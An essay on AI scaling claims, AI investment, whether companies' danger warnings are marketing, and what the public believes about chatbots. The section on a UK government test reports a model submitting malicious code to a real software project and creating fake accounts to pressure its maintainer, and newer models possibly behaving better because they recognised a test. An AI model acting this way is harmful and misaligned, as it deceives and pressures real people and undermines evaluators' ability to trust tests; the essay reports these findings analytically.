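In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That September, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the newsletter item *OpenAI Closes $122B Round at $852B Valuation*. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a venture to develop a $27 billion data centre campus in Louisiana, largely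 with borrowed money.

Only part of this spending depends on the scaling curve. Data centres also run existing models for paying customers, and that business could grow even if larger models were no better than today's. The scaling claim matters most for spending on larger training runs, and outsiders can rarely tell how a company divides its money between training models and running them.

### Who gains from each story

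Chip makers gain most clearly when investors believe in scaling, since scaling requires more chips. Cloud companies rent out the computers, and several also own stakes in the labs that rent them. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so part of the money they invest comes back as revenue. The labs gain because they can show a predictable curve to investors who cannot judge the research. Established labs also gain because few newcomers can compete if success depends on spending billions.

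Some people also benefit from the opposite claim, that scaling is dead. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a much smaller company, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He knew the subject as well as anyone, but his company could not hope to outspend OpenAI. Researchers with rival methods benefit too. Yann LeCun, who regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, left Meta to found a company based on a different approach.

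Investors who bet against AI companies profit if confidence in AI falls. In January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap and capable models made people doubt that AI needed so many chips, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. The investor Michael Burry disclosed bets against Nvidia later that year, although his published argument was mostly about how quickly chips lose their value.

Companies with a stake in scaling can spend far more on promoting it than sceptics can spend on disputing it. But the sceptics had a story that appealed to journalists, and in late 2024 it spread without much promotion.

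### GPT-4.5 and the reports of a wall

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next model was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Altman replied on X that "there is no wall". The model came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest yet. In a company podcast that April, the people who trained it said that loss had kept falling predictably with scale. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had used, so outsiders could not check that claim.

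GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own tests, it solved 37 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers in July 2025.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a much later model, in the loss figures OpenAI released in November 2026. GPT-4.5 was therefore very good at predicting text for its time, but OpenAI withdrew it because a cheaper base model with more reinforcement learning was a better product. The investment in GPT-4.5 did not pay off, at least not directly, even though the scaling curve held.

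According to the same blog, OpenAI's base models otherwise improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. So the reports of a slowdown were right about most of what OpenAI sold. Altman was also right if he meant that a larger model would still have lower loss.

Many people also concluded, wrongly, that AI as a whole was stalling. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, around the time that companies began using more reinforcement learning and letting models write out their reasoning. The fourth measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes the irony that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining was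 hitting a wall.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 and proposed that AI companies use perplexity, a measure equivalent to loss, to help set shared safety limits. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which is more predictable than web prose, so the figures are lower than those in the first table and not comparable with them.

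| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| Current models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
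| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities |

The last column is an interpretation of history, and much of what it lists came partly from post-training. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The standard formula instead predicts that the yearly fall will get slightly smaller if compute grows at a steady rate, because each year removes the same percentage of a shrinking loss. A floor on the loss would make the yearly fall shrink faster.

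This result is uncertain for several reasons. The faster rate rests on less than a year of models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test data is small, and it changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A test made of code also favours models trained on more code, even if they are no better at anything else. None of these problems would obviously produce a sharp bend in early 2026, and this year's results in mathematics make it unlikely that the improvement is an illusion.

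Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach on this test. If it were 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would look like an 8 percent improvement but would remove more than a third of the loss that could still be removed. Scaling enthusiasts can therefore fairly argue that small changes in loss may matter more from here on.

OpenAI has an interest in this graph because it suggests to investors that progress is speeding up. Pachocki wrote that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. But the graph also lets competitors see where OpenAI stands, and it shows nearly three years in which OpenAI's base models, GPT-4.5 aside, hardly improved. On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which also falls over time.

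### Bigger runs or better methods

A method that uses each chip twice as well is equivalent to having twice as many chips. By the 2020 exponent, going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the compute, or an equivalent mix of more compute and better methods. This estimate is rough, since the exponent comes from web text and ignores the floor.

The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that put the yearly gain from better methods at about three to four times. Over two years, the gain would be 9 to 16 times, and a training run two to four times larger would cover the rest.

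That matches an explanation by the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, on computers that had meanwhile become much more powerful. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If gw is right, the acceleration of 2026 is mostly catching up, and it should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog. It would also mean that scale and methods both mattered, and that OpenAI could not lower the loss by spending more until its researchers had solved a technical problem.

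Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested which methods matter by training small models with different combinations of the published recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that went into Gopher, and the leading companies keep their data private, so the proportions may be quite different at full size.

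The faster fall in loss has not yet produced an equally clear jump in what models can do. In a note published on 5 December, METR tentatively explained why OpenAI's loss breaks with its earlier trend while two broad indexes of capability do not. It suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

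OpenAI plotted its models' losses against the date, so the graph doesn't show whether the improvement came from bigger training runs or better methods. Raschka would like the same figures plotted against training compute, as a test of a scaling law requires. The cause matters to the people financing data centres. If most of the gain came from compute, their chips are hard to do without, but if it came from cleaner text and a few ideas, a rival with fewer chips may be able to copy it.

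## Are company warnings about dangerous AI a form of marketing?

A company that forecasts a far more capable model is making a sales pitch. Some critics also see a company's warning that its next model may be dangerous as advertising, because the warning implies that the model will be very capable.

An early example is OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2 but said the company would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". When Kelsey Piper tested GPT-2, it invented a president who resigned. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, arguing partly that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

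OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, it began with a version 8 percent of the full size, followed by one about a quarter of the full size, while selected research institutions studied the full model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's partners confirmed that GPT-2's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect. It also reports that OpenAI found no malicious uses of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI released the full version in November 2019.

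Outsiders therefore confirmed the model's ability but not the harm OpenAI had warned of, and withholding the model could not have stopped anyone determined to build a similar one. OpenAI also gave up very little by withholding it, since it had no product based on GPT-2. This does not make the warning dishonest, because nobody could know in February 2019 how people would use the model.

### "Criti-hype"

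In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about how powerful its product is and calls that power frightening. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can control minds repeats the company's sales claim. Vice later interviewed Vinsel about the same pattern in predictions of AI doom.

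Vinsel directed his accusation at critics, but it is more serious when the seller issues the warning. Buyers are sceptical of boasts, but a company that admits its product is dangerous seems to be speaking against its own interest, so people are more likely to believe it. In 1953, the tobacco industry's public relations advisers distrusted advertising for much the same reason.

A warning can also lead to rules that favor large firms. If testing and audits cost $10 million a year, a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend half of it on them, while a company with tens of billions would spend 0.1% or less. A company that calls its model too dangerous to publish also has a publicly acceptable reason to keep it from competitors.

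### David Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in a post of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

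He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy. Clark had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. 404 Media quotes Clark calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". This explanation is inflationary, much more so than the "black box" remark by Google's chief executive in 2023, because "creature" suggests something alive.

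Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rebutted the attack, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks was right that Anthropic wanted regulation, but that doesn't show it wanted to burden small competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks also had a stake, since venture capitalists make money from startups.

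### What a warning can prove

Outside confirmation shows whether a warning is true. What a company loses by issuing the warning is evidence of whether the company believes it. A company may sincerely believe a warning that is false, and a warning issued as marketing may happen to be true.

A company's willingness to lose money is evidence of sincerity because an insincere company would usually avoid the loss. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company is sincere or only wants attention. If a sincere company would publish an alarming essay 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 80 percent of the time, publication raises the probability of sincerity only from 50 to 53 percent. If a sincere company would accept a large loss half the time and an insincere one a tenth of the time, accepting the loss raises it from 50 to 83 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show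 why an observer learns almost nothing from a warning that costs the company little.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the broken signature scheme

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of putting it on general sale, because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The decision resembled OpenAI's in 2019, when that company initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used Mythos Preview as a leading example of AI's risk to computer security in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

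This time, outsiders could check a concrete result. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that the model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

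HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). They had as much reason as anyone to find a mistake in the attack, so the withdrawal is strong evidence of the model's ability. It is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because nobody had deployed HAWK. It is no evidence that Anthropic's warnings are sincere, because the finding cost the company little and was very good publicity. Restricting the model did cost Anthropic some sales, but the company hasn't said how many.

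Later cryptographic findings fit the marketing explanation less well. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* records that on 1 December Anthropic said it could undo a type of encryption thought safe even from quantum computers, but that this had no practical consequences for today's security systems. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods, so the public cannot check the findings. But Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The companies and the agency all said there was no immediate threat, which a company trying to frighten people would be unlikely to say.

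### The June order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers rather than try to separate users by nationality, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. Fortune (2026) reported that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. Customers got the models back on 1 July.

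The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger was real. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best products, just after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent. Anthropic later told investors that government actions could cost it revenue and harm its reputation (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)).

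A loss that someone else imposes on a company is not evidence of whether its warnings are sincere. But after June, Anthropic knew that a government worried about danger could take its products off the market overnight. In November, Amodei still proposed that the government should have the power to block model releases, and even training runs inside companies. He asked for a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which seems to be a complaint about June. A company that only wanted a reputation for powerful AI would have little reason to propose giving the government this power.

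Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is also good evidence, though it is about how customers use the model rather than what the model might do. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The government refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to a department post quoted in Fortune (2026). Anthropic could have avoided this by dropping its conditions.

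### A test by the British government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said attacking would be harmful.

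People did not have to take the company's word for this danger. It is also a poor advertisement, because customers will pay for skill at finding software flaws, but few businesses want an agent that deceives strangers. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Nobody has shown that the company lost customers because of the episode.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. Their better behaviour may be partly a response to the test, so outside testing may not settle these arguments.

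### The November delay

Amodei gave his most direct answer to the charge that such warnings are only talk in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. More than 100 technical employees were moving to safety work, joining dozens who had already moved.

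On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, readers disagreed about how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computers for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. A third pointed to the staff transfers, which are harder to explain as routine.

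The timing made the sacrifice smaller, since Anthropic had released its newest models only three weeks earlier. Its existing models also stayed on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the opening on the day of Amodei's essay, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed up 15.86 percent, which added $190 billion to the company's value, according to the Korean report by 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. The company had begun trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

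The evidence that the warning raised Anthropic's share price is poor. The whole market rose that day, and Alphabet gained 7.4 percent. The Korean report partly attributes Anthropic's rise to bargain hunters, since its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Investors probably already knew about the delay, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had reported on 19 November that the prospectus described a delay of that kind. The prospectus also warned that safety measures might slow the company relative to competitors and affect its revenue, so Anthropic could not have counted on gaining from the warning.

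### How much time it buys

Whether a delay reduces the danger is a separate question from its cost. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favours a much longer pause, estimated the effect of a delay with its model of how AI speeds up AI research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to study the waiting periods. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

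| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | The same milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

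The six-week delay has such a small effect because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and his figures are medians of wide distributions. The two analyses agree partly because they share a model, so neither confirms the other. Even so, a few days is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

The estimate also bears on sincerity, though less directly. If the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress towards powerful AI, rivals gain little ground from it, and the main thing Anthropic gives up is an earlier product launch. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if he is right, Anthropic may sincerely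 believe in the danger and wrongly think that small steps will help.

### The antitrust suit

Amodei's first call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), appeared on a Saturday in September. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had already disagreed.

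On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The theory makes economic sense, because companies that slow down together avoid an expensive race while their customers wait longer for better products. The cigarette companies made a comparable agreement in 1953 not to compete over health.

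But the subscribers could win without showing that any warning was false, because the antitrust question is whether companies agreed to restrain competition, and sincerely frightened companies can do that too. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which both a cautious company and a would-be cartel would want. The November delay is harder to fit into the theory, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage.

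Warnings can also be expensive. No court has ruled on the suit's claim, but four companies now have to defend themselves against it because of what their leaders said about the dangers of AI.

### Sincere, self-serving or both

One reason to think Amodei's warnings are sincere is that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the idea that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what he expects. One LessWrong commenter explains why a frightened person might build AI anyway. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. The argument is valid, but it assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals,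 which a self-interested founder would want to believe.

Amodei's legislative proposals also count against the charge of regulatory capture. He opposes letting federal law override most state safety rules, and he says that complying with AI regulation should not protect companies from liability. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for both the federal override and the protection. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

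The best evidence for reading the warnings as self-serving is what Anthropic told investors. Mowshowitz read the company's draft prospectus closely and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also says that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on that process. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios, Anthropic has also loosened a pledge to hold back dangerous models, so that it no longer applies if the company loses its lead.

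However, the prospectus doesn't fit the marketing theory well. If talk of catastrophe attracted money, Anthropic would have used it most freely when asking investors for $81 billion.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf says he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, and notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt practices it already follows. He also doubts that outside evaluators embedded in a company will stay independent if they earn a fraction of what its employees do and could one day apply for a job there. Karpf wrote this before Amodei set out his position on liability, which benefits Anthropic much less obviously.

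This mixed reading fits the 2026 evidence best, and it does not require anyone to lie. Investors may select AI companies much as the drug company in Holman and Bruner's simulation selected scientists. People who think AI is too dangerous to build do not start companies that build it, and people who think it is harmless have no reason to start a company devoted to safety. Founders who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that they should be the ones to build it can attract both money and staff.

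Nobody has produced internal documents showing that an AI company privately thought its public warnings were exaggerated. Such documents proved deceit in the tobacco case. The antitrust suit may produce some evidence either way if it gets far enough for the subscribers to demand the companies' internal messages.

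## What the public believes about how AI works, and where it learned it

The most common belief among Americans about how a chatbot works seems to be that it looks the answer up. Companies, critics and investors argue instead over whether it predicts, reasons or poses a danger.

In August 2025 Tavern Research and the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, polled 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses their public dataset, reports that 86 percent knew chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer could say what a chatbot does when asked something.

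| What the AI is doing when it answers | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| "looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| Following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

The second answer is the best of the four, although it leaves out what post-training adds. Some people had a reason to choose the database answer, since many chatbots can now search the web before they reply. Even then, the model composes the reply itself and can get it wrong.

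People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write. Thirty-nine percent correctly answered that it read huge amounts of text, while 33 percent thought that programmers wrote down rules and 23 percent that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 51 percent knew that a "hallucination" is something the AI makes up. The blog post concludes that the other half do not know AI can do this, which goes too far, because a person can know that chatbots invent things without knowing the word for it.

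Regular users did no better than anyone else. Of these, 27 percent chose word prediction and 44 percent chose the database.

The database belief makes a chatbot sound less capable than it is, since a database cannot write a new poem, but also more reliable, since people expect a looked-up fact to be correct. It also matches how people use chatbots. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked 239 American users, 68 percent said they used language models to find facts quickly, like a search engine.

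### The comparisons people choose

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...", which let people answer in their own words rather than choose from a pollster's categories, as in a multiple-choice poll. They collected 11,790 usable answers in 12 monthly samples between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of them into 20 groups.

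The largest groups compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent) and a robot (8 percent). Another 5 percent chose a library or encyclopedia, 4 percent a genie or similar figure, and 1 percent a god. Fifty-seven people, about 0.5 percent, called it a thief, although copyright disputes were in the news throughout.

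Over time, people compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent. Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to score how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound. Warmth scores rose by 41 percent, while competence scores fell by 8 percent.

Those scores are rough. One participant wrote that AI is "a computer predicting the next word" with no understanding, and the method rated this as warm. The trend in human-like metaphors is easier to believe, because "teacher" and "friend" clearly refer to people and "computer" does not.

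### Who speaks in news about AI

Poll answers do not show where beliefs came from. One likely source is the news, and researchers have repeatedly counted whom journalists quote.

In 2018 Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives (*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). Industry supplied 33 percent of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as universities (*How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). Researchers in Canada found similar results.

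Newer counts are similar. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, cites a 2023 analysis of 1,000 articles in which journalists quoted companies by far the most, and no civil society group was among the 25 most-quoted people or organisations. It also cites a 2024 study of *The New York Times*. According to Tech Policy Press' summary of that study, *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, 67 percent of the people the newspaper quoted worked in commercial technology. The other 33 percent included academics and officials.

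These counts show that companies have the most chances to describe AI to the public, but not what the companies said. A story about a new product will naturally quote its maker, and an executive discussing prices or jobs isn't explaining how a model works. Birhane and colleagues argue that the press often repeats company claims with little scrutiny, but a tally of names can't confirm that. The *60 Minutes* broadcast about Bengali is better evidence, though it is a single case.

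The most common mistake about chatbots is the belief that they look up exact answers in a database. AI companies rarely describe them this way, and in the Munich copyright case OpenAI argued nearly the opposite. People more likely carried the idea over from search engines, which they had used for twenty years before chatbots arrived. If so, the belief spread without anyone paying to promote it. It may still help the companies, since people who think a chatbot looks up facts have less reason to check its answers.

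### Slogans and self-descriptions

Companies also describe their products directly, and *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. Replika, which sells a companion chatbot, advertises "The AI companion who cares", while OpenAI has written about "tools" that can improve daily life. These descriptions can sell products to different customers.

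Chatbots also describe themselves, and ChatGPT became known for telling users that it was an AI language model without feelings or opinions. Such statements probably taught people little about how the models work, since regular users did no better than others in the Searchlight poll. Chatbots' accounts of their own workings are also unreliable, as Claude's description of its arithmetic showed.

People may learn more from how a product behaves than from anything it says about itself. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 52 percent of American adults used language models by March 2025, and that 65 percent of those users had held spoken, back-and-forth conversations with one. Chen and colleagues review earlier research in which people attributed more human traits to machines that looked human or behaved politely.

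### Changing only the description

Chen and colleagues tested whether descriptions of language models change people's beliefs, using three videos, each under five minutes long. The "machine" video explained that language models "simply predict what word comes next". The "tool" video described uses and gave tips. The "companion" video compared talking to a model to talking to a close friend who truly cares, and called language models "social and intelligent beings". To isolate the effect of the description, the videos shared a narrator, an introduction and a section on training data.

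In November 2024, researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. In August 2025, another 604 people went through the same procedure and also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta.

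| Outcome | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 mental capacities (1 to 7) | Companion video against the other groups | 2.76 against 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning (1 to 7) | Companion video against the other groups | 5.00 against 4.47 |
| Trust in the model's outputs (1 to 7) | Tool video against companion video | 4.77 against 4.31 |
| Confidence in using a model (1 to 7) | Tool video against no video | 5.39 against 4.70 |
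| Overall feelings about models (1 to 7) | Machine video against no video | 4.98 against 4.48 |
| Agreeing with Theta when it contradicted itself | Machine video against all participants | 57% against 62% |

The companion video led people to see models as having more of a mind, and the effect appeared again nine months later. But its viewers trusted the outputs less than viewers of the tool video did. A company that wants customers to rely on its product for work may therefore do better to call it a "tool" than a "friend".

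The machine video, a deflationary explanation, made people more careful only in that they were more likely to reject answers from Theta that contradicted themselves. Participants answered eight questions with two options each, such as whether it is possible to dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Every group went along with Theta between 74 and 77 percent of the time, and the videos made no significant difference to this overall rate.

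This caution is limited. Overall, participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones, because the questions were too obscure for most people to know the answers. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the machine video helped people spot wrong answers that were consistent, which are the errors that most often fool users.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested shorter descriptions, using eight pairs of invented products, such as two online health services. Each product had a human-like description and a plain one. The 954 participants saw one product of each pair described in human-like language and the other in plain language, and chose which they would trust more. Overall, they were no more likely to choose the product described in human-like language.

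Some kinds of wording had a small effect. In the first of the two studies, when a pitch used words about thinking, such as "know" or "decide", 363 of 642 choices (57 percent) went to the human-like version. When it used words about acting independently, such as "choose" or "monitor", the human-like version got about 52 percent, hardly more than chance. Some participants wrote that they were only picking the lesser of two evils, so a choice between two products is a weak measure of how much anyone trusts either.

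Emily Bender, one of the study's four authors, is a leading critic of human-like language about AI, so the overall result went against a view she has long argued for. The result also fits poorly with the metaphor study, in which people who described AI in warmer terms trusted it more, though that may be because people who already trust AI choose warmer words.

### Knowing less and wanting it more

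Most people expect those who understand AI best to be the most eager to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that about two thirds to three quarters of each of four groups predicted this. All 36 senior executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

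Tully and colleagues gave people multiple-choice tests about AI and found that those who scored higher were less willing to use it. Among 234 undergraduates, willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments was 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale for each extra correct answer out of 25, or about half a point lower for ten more correct answers. They found the link again in a study of 401 people's reported use and in three samples of about 1,000 people each.

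The link between knowledge of AI and willingness to use it is modest. Going by the studies' test statistics, knowledge explained about 10 percent of the variation in willingness in the strongest of the first four studies of individuals, and about 0.5 percent in the weakest. The link also reversed for some tasks. People who knew more were less keen to use AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, but keener to use it for tasks that do not.

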